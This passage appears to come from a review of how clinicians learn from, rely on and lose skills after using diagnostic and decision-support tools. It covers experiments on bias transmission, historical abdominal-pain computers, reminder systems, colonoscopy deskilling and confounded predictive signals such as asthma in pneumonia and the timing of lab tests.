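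The same could happen to a diagnostic model fitted to doctors' inconsistent judgements. In principle, a tool that displays probabilities would largely avoid the problem, because it could show 53 per cent in a case where a yes-or-no tool would have to give a definite answer.

Another 50 people judged 300 sets, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. They could not copy the network's answer when they first answered, but their first answers still shifted towards "sad", from 49.9 per cent of sets before they saw any of the network's answers to 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no detectable shift.

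This difference arose partly because the network was more biased than the human partners and partly because people treated it differently. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network's answers as another person's, the share of "sad" answers reached only 55.3 per cent. When they presented human answers as an AI's, the share reached 54.6 per cent. People therefore seem to learn more from the same output when they believe it comes from an AI, and the same may be true of clinicians who know that their hospital has vetted a tool.

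In a further experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, an accurate one, and one with random errors. They again gave their own estimate first. After 30 trials with each, the biased algorithm had pushed their estimates up by about 2 points, and the accurate one had reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their own bias averaged 5 points and grew as they used it more.

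People reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both. A hospital that asks its staff whether a faulty tool has changed their judgement could therefore be wrongly reassured.

These experiments add to the evidence that people absorb an AI's tendencies, because participants gave their first answer to each question before seeing the AI's. In the face experiment, though, people may again have learned only that one answer was common. The AI was also still in use throughout the experiments, so they do not test what happens after it is withdrawn.

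### From coloured cells to patients

Judging a picture with one relevant feature is much simpler than assessing a patient. The students could do the task almost perfectly alone, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a tool for something that easy. Vicente and colleagues argue that the risk could be greater in harder tasks, where people have more reason to rely on advice and less chance of spotting a mistake. That is plausible, but a harder task could also make the tool's errors harder to learn. In the experiment, the AI was wrong about every sample of one easily recognised kind, so its error was very easy to learn. A real tool's errors are usually scattered over many features, and some come from confounded signals, which accompany the outcome in the records for reasons that have little to do with the disease. A clinician might follow such errors while using the tool without learning any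 pattern from them.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to experienced clinicians, because the participants in the cell experiments were students and online volunteers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the least experienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among the most experienced it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so experience reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. These figures don't show whether the radiologists repeated the errors afterwards, and someone who has read thousands of mammograms has a much better established criterion for judging them than a student has for judging coloured cells after learning a rule a few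 minutes earlier.

The medical students also never found out whether their diagnoses were right. Clinicians on a ward eventually find out about some of theirs, when a biopsy result arrives or a patient deteriorates, and this might correct a clinician who had picked up a tool's mistake.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave this kind of outcome feedback to physicians recruited online for two experiments. They analysed results from 105 doctors in the first and 118 in the second. The doctors averaged more than ten years' experience. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

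The classification was worthless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. At the end, the doctors rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
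| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

After seeing sixty outcomes, the doctors still wrongly believed that the drug worked better in the patients the AI had picked out, and in the second experiment they also believed that a drug with no effect worked. In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues measured the doctors' attitude to AI and how reliable they thought this AI was. Neither detectably affected how often the doctors gave the drug.

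The feedback was hard to use because the doctors' own decisions shaped it. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 19 of the 30 recover. She treated 17 of the other 30 and saw about 14 recover. If she compared all the patients in each group, the AI seemed to be right. She would have discovered the AI's mistake only by comparing the treated patients in one group with those in the other, because about 70 per cent of them recovered in both.

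This can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with or without the drug, and the ratings differed just as much. But the typical doctor still saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients take the drug and recover, and only about eight of the others. Vinas and colleagues suggest that when treatment and recovery are both common, people tend to see a cause where there is none. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were also close to 70, the percentage who recovered with the drug, so some doctors may have forgotten to allow for recoveries without it.

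Vinas and colleagues accept that trusting the classification may have been a sensible response to uncertainty in the first experiment. A typical doctor treated so few patients that chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 28 points between the two groups' recovery rates. Her results were therefore compatible with a modest real difference, and she had no other information about the patients or the disease. The doctors' belief in the useless drug in the second experiment is harder to defend, because a typical doctor had about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients to compare, enough to make a large benefit very unlikely.

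The experiments did not test bias transmission. The AI's label stayed on the screen, and because nothing else distinguished one patient from another, the doctors could not have applied a learned association without it. The mistake may not be specific to AI, since an earlier version with internet volunteers gave similar results without presenting the classification as an AI's.

These results make it doubtful that experience on a ward would by itself correct a tool's errors. The doctors saw an immediate, unambiguous outcome for every patient, which is better feedback than almost any clinician gets. To use it well, they would have had to ignore the AI for a while, treat the two groups alike, and compare the results. A doctor in an experiment can do that without harming anyone, but on a ward it would mean withholding a drug from the patients who, as far as she knows, are most likely to benefit.

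## Hospital studies of tools in use and after removal

Surgeons in Leeds put a diagnostic computer on their unit more than fifty years ago, and the doctors' own diagnoses improved while it was there. The project had most of the problems that still make hospital studies hard to interpret. One is that hospitals usually introduce a tool together with new paperwork and extra attention, which often end when the tool is removed.

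### A computer for abdominal pain

The Leeds group, led by the surgeon Tim de Dombal, studied acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that began less than a week before the patient came to hospital. The cause may be appendicitis, which needs an operation before the appendix bursts, or something that will pass without treatment. At the time, doctors told these apart mostly from the patient's account of the symptoms and a physical examination.

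Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, describes how the system worked. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and signs on a structured form, and a research assistant typed them into the computer. The program then applied Bayes' rule to seven possible diagnoses. In its simplest form, the calculation is

P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

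where ∝ means "is proportional to". The program's mapping was therefore little more than a table showing how common each disease was and how often each finding occurred in it. To take invented figures, if pain moves to the lower right in 70 per cent of patients with appendicitis and 10 per cent of those with harmless pain, this finding multiplies the odds of appendicitis by seven. A doctor could learn a relation like that.

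Doctors also had something to learn from these percentages, because their own estimates of them were poor. Hasman reports that the Leeds group's program became significantly less accurate when the group replaced the recorded percentages with clinicians' estimates.

In the first trial, de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues compared the program with doctors on 304 patients (*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, 1972). The program was right in 91.8 per cent of cases, and the most senior doctor to see the patient was right in 79.6 per cent.

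Fourteen years later, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a much larger study of the program in ordinary hospitals, covering 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British centres. The study compared a baseline period with a second period in which doctors had the forms and, in most cases, the computer. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, diagnosed correctly in 45.6 per cent of cases at baseline and 65.3 per cent in the second period. The proportion of appendices that burst before surgery fell by about half, and so did the proportion of operations that found nothing needing surgery.

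Part of the rise in accuracy came from doctors leaving fewer diagnoses blank once they had the forms, because Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error. But firm wrong diagnoses also fell, from 44.0 to 31.3 per cent of cases. Among cases with a firm diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 51 to 68 per cent, so most of the improvement came from more accurate diagnoses rather than fewer blanks.

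The doctors had access to the program, so these figures do not measure their unaided performance. The program ranked the correct diagnosis first in 68.2 per cent of the cases entered, so a doctor who always copied its answer would have scored about as well as the doctors in the study did.

### The form, the feedback and the computer

Adams and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the package's parts. In four of the hospitals, they divided 112 doctors into groups given the forms alone, the forms with the computer, the forms with reports on their own performance, or all three. Accuracy rose from 45.7 per cent at baseline to 56.7 per cent with the forms alone and 64.8 per cent with the forms and computer. With all three, every hospital averaged at least 68 per cent. They concluded that the forms and the computer had contributed about equally.

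Friedman and Wyatt interpreted the same data very differently. In a reanalysis cited by Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, they examined the improvement six months after the system arrived. Of a 27 per cent improvement, they attributed 14 to the forms, 13 to the monthly feedback and only 1 to the computer's advice (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The two analyses may differ because Friedman and Wyatt looked at the sixth month rather than the whole period, and doctors with only the forms may have caught up by then. Liu and colleagues warn that the evidence for both analyses is weak, since the eight centres followed different protocols and amounted to eight separate studies.

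The better evidence is a randomised trial that Wellwood and colleagues published in 1992. They assigned 40 junior doctors in an emergency department to four groups. The table shows the results as Liu and colleagues recalculated them.

| What the doctors had | Doctors | Patients | Appendicitis cases the doctor recognised | Patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 12 | 1,610 | 28.4% | 42.8% |
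| Forms | 8 | 1,598 | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Forms and computer | 12 | 986 | 47.9% | 38.5% |
| Forms, computer and monthly feedback | 8 | 999 | 45.6% | 34.2% |

Most of the gain in recognising appendicitis appeared with the forms alone. Adding the computer made no difference to admissions and raised recognition of appendicitis by a further 5.5 percentage points. But only 165 patients in these two groups had the disease, and a rough interval around the difference runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 21. Doctors in the forms-and-computer group had the program's output before making their diagnosis in only 39 per cent of cases. The trial therefore shows that the forms help, but leaves the value of the computer's advice uncertain.

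Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, had already credited the forms and the feedback with much of the benefit. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, he tested the original program on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals, where its accuracy was between 48 and 59 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the clinicians. Clinicians can't improve much by copying a program that is less accurate than they are.

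A form could help by making the doctor ask every patient the same questions, which should raise her consistency in the lens model's sense. It also shows her which findings matter, though not how much. She might remember the list afterwards, and a hospital could easily mistake this for learning from the computer.

But forms don't always help. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) reports on 3,073 patients at a Swedish hospital whose doctors used a structured form. Of the first diagnoses, 54 per cent were correct, compared with 58 per cent in a baseline year without the full form. The periods differed, so the form may not have caused the decline, but it clearly didn't produce the 11-point gain that Adams and colleagues reported.

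The most direct evidence on absorption from this research has received less attention. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared three kinds of support for inexperienced doctors in a London hospital and a Yorkshire one, with 12,506 patients in all. Some doctors had only structured forms, some also had live advice from the computer, and some had the forms and a computer-based teaching package. Doctors with the teaching package did at least as well as those with live advice, and both groups did better than doctors with forms alone.

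Doctors who had studied with the computer beforehand seem to have learned something useful that they applied at the bedside. But De Dombal and colleagues compared groups of doctors from different periods without randomising them, so better staff or extra enthusiasm could explain some of the difference. The package was also deliberate teaching, like the sore-throat training in Pennsylvania. It shows that doctors can apply what they learn from a computer to their patients, but not that they learn it just by using the tool.

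### When the computer went away

In *Human and Computer-aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1974), de Dombal and colleagues extended the Leeds series to 552 patients. During the group's early trial, the doctors' diagnoses improved markedly, and the share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36 to 4 per cent. After the trial closed in August 1972, this share and the rate of unnecessary operations rose back towards their old levels.

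The relapse after the trial may mean that the doctors had learned little that lasted, but there are other possible explanations. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that doctors gained a short-term benefit from the discipline of the system and its constant feedback. But the forms, the feedback and the computer all went when the trial ended, so it's impossible to tell from the relapse which of them had improved the results. Junior doctors also change posts often, and if those who had learned from the system left, the unit's results would get worse even if they remembered everything. And a rate as low as 4 per cent on a single unit would probably have risen somewhat anyway.

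Other hospitals chose to stop using the system. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, studied seven health districts in north-west England that had introduced it on trial in 1987. After 12 months, only two still used it routinely. Hasman blames the time it took, about five minutes at the computer per diagnosis, which is a lot for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day.

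Doctors also tend not to consult a tool when they feel sure. Hasman describes a study of emergency department trainees who were more than 90 per cent confident of their diagnoses, although fewer than 60 per cent were correct. Doctors in the study by Adams and colleagues, too, skipped the computer when they thought the diagnosis was obvious. A doctor who does this never sees that the program's answer differs from hers in the cases where she is confident but wrong, and those cases could teach her the most.

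### Reminders that left no trace

Two studies of another kind of tool are often cited as evidence that doctors learn nothing lasting from computers. The first, McDonald's *Protocol-based computer reminders* (1976), tested printed prompts in an outpatient clinic. A program checked each patient's record against 390 rules and printed a suggestion for the doctor when a rule applied. For example, if a patient took a diuretic, it suggested checking their blood potassium.

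Nine physicians took part. Some had the reminders for about two months and then worked without them, while the others did the reverse. They acted on 51 per cent of the relevant events with a reminder and 22 per cent without one. The order made no significant difference. If the reminders had taught the physicians anything lasting, those who started with them should have done better in the period without them than those who started without them.

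McDonald concluded that the physicians had failed to act because people can't keep track of so much information, not because they lacked knowledge. Tang agrees in *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, and thinks physicians accepted the reminders readily because the rules matched what they already intended to do.

*A Clinical Decision Support System for Prevention of Venous Thromboembolism* (Durieux, Nizard and colleagues, 2000) reports the second study, which covered 1,971 patients in the orthopaedic surgery department of a Paris teaching hospital. The researchers installed a program that told doctors how to prevent blood clots after an operation. They switched it on for three ten-week periods, alternating with four ten-week control periods, and left four weeks between periods.

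Prescriptions followed the guidelines 94.9 per cent of the time with the program on and 82.8 per cent with it off. Each time Durieux and colleagues removed the program, prescribing returned to its earlier level. This is strong evidence that the program caused the improvement, because an unrelated change in the department is very unlikely to have come and gone three times on the same schedule. It is equally strong evidence that the improvement did not last even a few weeks after the program was removed.

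### Did these tools show doctors anything to learn?

These results may differ from those of the experiments on lung scans and coloured cells because the reminders and the clot program gave instructions. A doctor who reads "check the potassium" is told what to do but doesn't see a signal paired with a risk in case after case, so she has no association between them to learn.

This explanation fits McDonald's study only loosely. His reminders did state a relation, and more plainly than most risk scores do (for example, this patient takes a diuretic, so check the potassium). But the physicians met only 327 events with reminders, or about 36 each, and these could come from any of 390 rules, so most rules can have come up only a few times for any one physician, if at all. The physicians also mostly knew the rules already, so they had little to learn except the habit of remembering them.

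A later experiment suggests that giving reasons would not have changed much. McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980), in *Physician response to computer reminders*, added references to the medical literature to some of the reminders and kept reprints close by. Physicians responded no more often to these reminders, and the references did not lead them to read the articles. A physician who has forgotten to order a test needs a reminder, and an article explaining why the test matters adds little to that.

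The Paris program is a better test because it dealt with a single recurring decision. Doctors could in principle have learned which patients needed which protection, but they seem not to have, which counts against the idea that repetition is enough for learning. That fits the nutrition experiments, in which recommendations taught people little. However, more than four fifths of the prescriptions were already correct without the program. The remaining mistakes may have been slips by busy doctors who knew the guideline, in which case the program was another reminder.

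Interviews with clinicians make the explanation more plausible for tools with compulsory responses. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors in two Brisbane hospitals that score patients' vital signs. At certain scores, a nurse must examine the patient and call a doctor. Some of them thought that these fixed responses discouraged staff from thinking about why a patient was getting worse. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this is, and nobody tested what the staff had learned. But a nurse who must respond to a score of 5 has less reason to work out what produced it.

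The explanation therefore has some support, but no one has tested it properly. To do so, researchers would have to show some doctors a predicted risk and others an instruction, on the same ward and for the same decision, and then take both away. A Dutch team has made this comparison but has not studied what happens after removal.

### The same model as a number and as advice

Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, look back on two studies of a model for nausea and vomiting after surgery, both at the University Medical Center Utrecht. The model is simple enough to write out. For a patient with risk p,

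ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.12 − 0.017 × age + 0.36 (woman) − 0.50 (smoker) + 0.60 (earlier nausea after surgery, or motion sickness) + 0.48 (abdominal or middle-ear surgery) + 0.35 (inhaled anaesthetic) − 1.16 (going home the same day)

A 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, gets motion sickness and stays in hospital after abdominal surgery with an inhaled anaesthetic has a risk of about 77 per cent. For a male smoker of the same age who also stays overnight but has none of the other risk factors, it is about 26 per cent. The anaesthetist knows all these facts, and each one always raises or always lowers the risk. By the standards set out at the start, a doctor could easily learn this mapping.

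In the first study, Kappen and colleagues randomised 79 physicians, who treated more than 12,000 patients over two years. Half saw each patient's risk on the screen throughout the operation, without advice on what to do. These physicians gave significantly more drugs to prevent nausea than the other half, but their patients were just as likely to be sick.

In the second study, the screen added a recommendation based on the risk, and Kappen and colleagues compared the periods before and after this change. Physicians changed their prescribing more than in the first study, and fewer patients were sick. The two formats were not compared in a randomised trial, and most of the physicians had already heard the results of the first study, which may have made them readier to prescribe. Still, the largest changes were among high-risk patients, as the model would lead one to expect.

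Physicians said in interviews and a survey that a probability alone took effort to use, especially in decisions they normally made by intuition. An instruction can therefore change care more than a number does while they are on the screen. But if the nutrition experiments are a guide, physicians could learn more from the number because it takes more effort to use.

It would be worth analysing the two studies together to test what physicians retain after a model is withdrawn. Of the 42 physicians in the second study, 34 had taken part in the first, and all of them were working without the model before the recommendations appeared. If, during that period, physicians who had seen the risks in the first study matched drugs to patients' risk more closely than those who had been controls, they had probably learned the mapping. If the two groups prescribed alike, two years of seeing the risks had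 little lasting effect on prescribing.

### How learning hides in the control group

Kappen and colleagues also noticed that the control physicians gave more preventive drugs to patients at higher risk, although they never saw the model's output. They may simply have been good anaesthetists, or they may have been more careful because researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect) or learned something from colleagues who had the tool. Nobody had recorded the physicians' habits before the trial, so it's impossible to tell from the data which of these explanations apply.

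The last of them is *contamination*, in which the intervention also affects the control group. It is a particular problem for tools that clinicians learn from. Suppose researchers randomise patients instead of doctors, so that an anaesthetist sees the model's risk estimate for about half her patients. After a few months, she can estimate the risk for the others as well. She then treats the control patients better than she used to, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

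If the tool's full effect is T, and the doctor carries a share c of it to her control patients, the trial will measure

T × (1 − c)

If the tool reduces nausea from 40 to 30 per cent and the doctor carries over 60 per cent of that benefit to her control patients, their rate falls to 34 per cent. The measured effect is then 4 percentage points, when the true effect is 10. The researchers would need about six times as many patients to detect the smaller difference as reliably. If she learned the mapping perfectly, the measured effect would be zero, and the hospital might scrap a tool that had helped patients in both groups.

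Harm can go undetected in the same way. A doctor who learns a tool's error will repeat it with her control patients. Both groups will then do worse than they would have without the trial, and comparing them will reveal little or none of the harm.

Liu and colleagues raise the possibility of leakage between groups in Wellwood's trial, though they think it would have had to be substantial to alter the findings. Researchers can reduce leakage by randomising doctors, as Kappen and colleagues did in Utrecht, or whole hospitals, which works better because doctors on the same team talk to each other. But a few dozen doctors are hard to divide evenly. In the Utrecht trial, 38 per cent of patients in the group with the tool went home the same day, against 27 per cent in the control group, and going home the same day is associated with a much lower risk of nausea.

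Records from before the trial also help. If doctors are learning from the tool in a trial that randomises patients, the control group should steadily improve after the tool arrives, although practice and new treatments can produce the same trend. Kappen and colleagues say that if they could repeat their trial, they might observe all the physicians for a while beforehand.

### Fewer warnings in Nairobi

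*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) followed clinicians' learning while the tool was still on. It compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits at 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. AI Consult, which is built on a large language model from OpenAI, reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light, with an explanation when it finds a problem. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program.

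As the study went on, clinicians who saw the program's warnings also became less likely to trigger a red light in the first place. This is better evidence of learning than a fall in errors, because the first warning of a visit reflects what the clinician did before the program had commented on that patient. People's first answers in the face experiment described earlier were informative for the same reason. The program also ran for the comparison group without showing those clinicians its warnings, so Korom and colleagues could check whether warnings were becoming rarer for everyone.

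It is less clear what the clinicians learned, because the program assessed only their notes. A clinician who got several red lights for a missing temperature might start measuring temperature, or she might just start writing it down. She might also learn which phrases kept the light green. The reviewers' findings suggest that care improved, but the reviewers also worked from the records, and fuller notes can make the same care look better.

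The clinicians also knew that the program would check each visit, which may have made them more careful, but that effect would wear off once the program was gone. Researchers could test how much of the improvement clinicians could maintain on their own by hiding the program's results from some of them while it kept counting red lights.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known study of performance without a tool suggests the opposite. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as she works.

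Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

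| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused and less motivated when they search without it.

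If they are right, the doctors stopped doing something they used to do, such as looking carefully behind each fold of the bowel. That would be deskilling rather than an absorbed association, because the doctors did not take on a rule from the AI.

Critics offered other explanations. In a response published by the Science Media Centre, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed to workload. The centres did 795 examinations in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three. Doctors who see many more patients may examine each one less carefully, with or without AI. The study also had no comparison centre that never introduced AI, so it can't rule out changes in who came for colonoscopy or how the centres worked.

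The detection rate with the AI on gives some support to the critics. Randomised trials have mostly found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas. If the only change in Poland had been that doctors came to rely on the AI, one would expect them to detect adenomas with it at least as often as they had before it arrived. Instead, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of examinations to 25.3 per cent. A heavier workload would produce such a drop, but so could chance, or an AI too weak to make up for doctors' reduced attention.

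The study still usefully illustrates contamination. If the centres had looked only at the second period, they would have seen 25.3 per cent with the AI and 22.4 per cent without, and might have concluded that the AI helped a little. If deskilling caused the fall, this apparent benefit would arise only because the AI had made the same doctors worse on the days without it. They would have lost 3.1 points with the AI, which is T in the notation above, and 6.0 points without it, which makes c about 1.9. The comparison would show a gain of 2.9 points when the true effect was a loss of 3.1. A trial in which each doctor works both with and without a tool can therefore overstate the tool's value as well as understate it.

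### A missing aid or a changed person

People often describe any fall after a tool's removal as a loss of skill, although the clinician may only be missing the tool. The fall has two parts:

performance off − performance on = (performance before − performance on) + (performance off − performance before)

The first bracket measures the effect of losing the aid, and the second measures the change that remains in the clinician or her surroundings. In Paris, the first bracket accounted for the whole fall of about 12 points. The doctors returned to their old level, so they had neither learned nor lost anything detectable. In Poland, performance without the AI was 2.9 points below performance with it. This difference combined a gain of 3.1 points in the first bracket with a loss of 6.0 in the second, so the evidence for deskilling comes entirely from the comparison with the period before the AI.

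Even if performance falls below its level before the tool was introduced, the clinicians' own judgement may not have changed. A hospital that installs a risk score may drop the paper checklist it used before, or stop sending a senior nurse round at midnight. If the score then stops working, the staff have neither the new aid nor the old one. Patients would be as badly off as if the nurses had forgotten how to judge them, but retraining the nurses would do little good, and the remedy would be to bring back the checklist.

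Records of care also depend on both what clinicians know and what they remember to do. McDonald's physicians neglected tests even though they could probably have explained why the tests mattered. Similarly, a doctor in Paris might have learned something from the clot program that did not show in her prescriptions. Written cases could reveal this learning because they present the relevant facts and ask for a judgement, without the distractions of a busy ward. A doctor who does well on the cases but badly on the ward needs her reminder back. She has probably lost a skill if she does worse on both than she did before the tool was introduced.

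## Cases in which a signal predicts well but misleads care

In the experiments on bias transmission, the simulated AI was wrong about some cases, and people learned its mistakes. People can also learn something harmful from an accurate tool, because a signal may predict an outcome well without being a sound reason for a treatment decision.

Signals that predict well but mislead care fall into three kinds. Some are confounded by treatment, meaning patients with the signal do well or badly because of the care they get. Some reflect clinicians' own behaviour, such as the decision to order a test. Others predict well only in one hospital or one group of patients. Most of the evidence comes from models and patient records, so it shows what clinicians could wrongly learn from a tool rather than what they have learned.

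### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of their methods produced rules that people could read, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients in the records. Doctors usually sent the asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well. But the project meant to use predicted risk to decide who needed a hospital bed, so the rule that asthma lowers risk was dangerous because it could have kept asthmatics from getting the care they needed.

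The death rate in the records is a mixture of two risks. If asthmatics either go to intensive care or stay at home, then

recorded risk = s × (risk in intensive care) + (1 − s) × (risk at home)

where s is the share who go to intensive care. To take invented figures, suppose that s is 90 per cent, and that 5 per cent of asthmatics die in intensive care and 25 per cent at home. The recorded risk is then 7 per cent. About 11 per cent of all patients in the project's data died, so a model would correctly predict that asthmatics do better than average.

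A doctor who uses this model sees that it gives patients with asthma lower risks, and she comes to find asthma reassuring. Working without the tool, she puts an asthmatic patient's risk of death at 7 per cent and sends him home, where his risk is 25 per cent. If she and her colleagues did this with half of all asthmatic patients, the death rate across the whole group would be 15 per cent instead of 7.

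The doctor would be slow to learn from experience that she was wrong. As long as most asthmatics still go to intensive care, she will see most of them recover, as the model predicted. Feedback on outcomes could have exposed the faulty AI in the coloured-cell experiments, but here it would seem to support the doctor's mistaken judgement.

The researchers did not deploy a model with this rule. Their most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of data, the best network gave a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived in 86 per cent of pairs, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression. The researchers rejected the networks because these had surely learned the asthma pattern too and might have learned others that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern, because they could correct it by changing a single weight.

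In a later talk, Caruana (2017) said the pattern also arose because asthmatics tend to seek medical help sooner. Early treatment saves lives too, but a patient who came early keeps some of that advantage even if the doctor sends him home. The records can't show how much each reason contributed, and it would be unethical to find out by withholding intensive care from asthmatics at random.

Whether the pattern is an error depends on how it is used. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana pointed out that an insurer should take the pattern into account when predicting how many patients will survive under the usual care. A doctor should not use it to decide whether to give a patient that care.

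### Blood tests at four in the morning

Hospital records also reflect what clinicians were thinking. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 kinds of laboratory test among 669,452 patients of two large Boston hospitals. They compared how well the test result and the timing of the order predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind.

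For 233 of the 272 tests, having the test was associated with a difference in survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. Survival was usually lower among patients who had the test, but it was higher for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests and others common at routine check-ups. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of these the timing predicted better than the result.

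The white blood cell count, which can rise in an infection, is one example. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4 per cent survived, compared with 93.0 per cent of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4 per cent of those with an abnormally high count at that hour. The time since the previous count was an even stronger predictor. When less than a day had passed, 78.9 per cent of patients with a normal count survived. When at least a year had passed, more than 95 per cent survived even with an abnormal count.

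The timing of a blood test can indicate illness without causing it. Doctors generally see only sick patients at 4 am, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless they are worried. The order therefore reflects the doctor's suspicion, which she formed from the patient's complaint, examination and history. Much of that information never reaches the database in a form a model can use. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, so timing might add less to a model that also included the patient's diagnoses.

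Similar traces appear in other data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics and found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found a lower predicted risk for patients with no recorded blood urea measurement, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. Developers now know about the problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, which describes a 2026 prediction model, lists tests ordered on suspicion among its sources of bias.

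Suppose a clinician learns from a tool that a blood test at 4 am is a sign of danger. If a colleague ordered the test, this is useful because she learns that another doctor was worried. If she ordered it herself, the tool's higher score partly reflects her own worry. Taking the score as confirmation would be *double counting*, or treating the same evidence as two independent pieces.

A clinician could do harm by learning from the tool that patients who have not been tested are safe. Most of them are, because their doctors saw no reason to test them. But a patient whose illness everyone has missed has not been tested either, so the tool gives him a low risk score too. He is the patient who most needs a second opinion, and the tool cannot provide one because its score reflects his doctors' earlier judgement that he did not need tests.

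The association between the hour of a blood test and how sick the patient is also depends on local routine. If a ward starts taking blood from every patient at 4 am for the morning round, the hour no longer helps to tell sick patients from well ones. A nurse who has learned the old pattern will then worry about the wrong patients. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on such patterns might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied.

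### Signals that fail elsewhere

Some signals have even less to do with the patient's illness. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee on neural networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such features can predict well if, for example, the Covid images came from different hospitals than the others. A doctor is unlikely to start diagnosing Covid from a text marker, but she might start looking for disease around the shoulder if a heat map kept highlighting that area.

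The race terms in kidney and lung equations are a more disputed example. Laboratories use a patient's creatinine (a waste product) level, age and sex to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. A low value means poor function. For about two decades, the main American equations also took into account whether the patient was Black. A 1999 equation raised a Black patient's eGFR by 21 per cent, and its 2009 successor raised it by 16 per cent.

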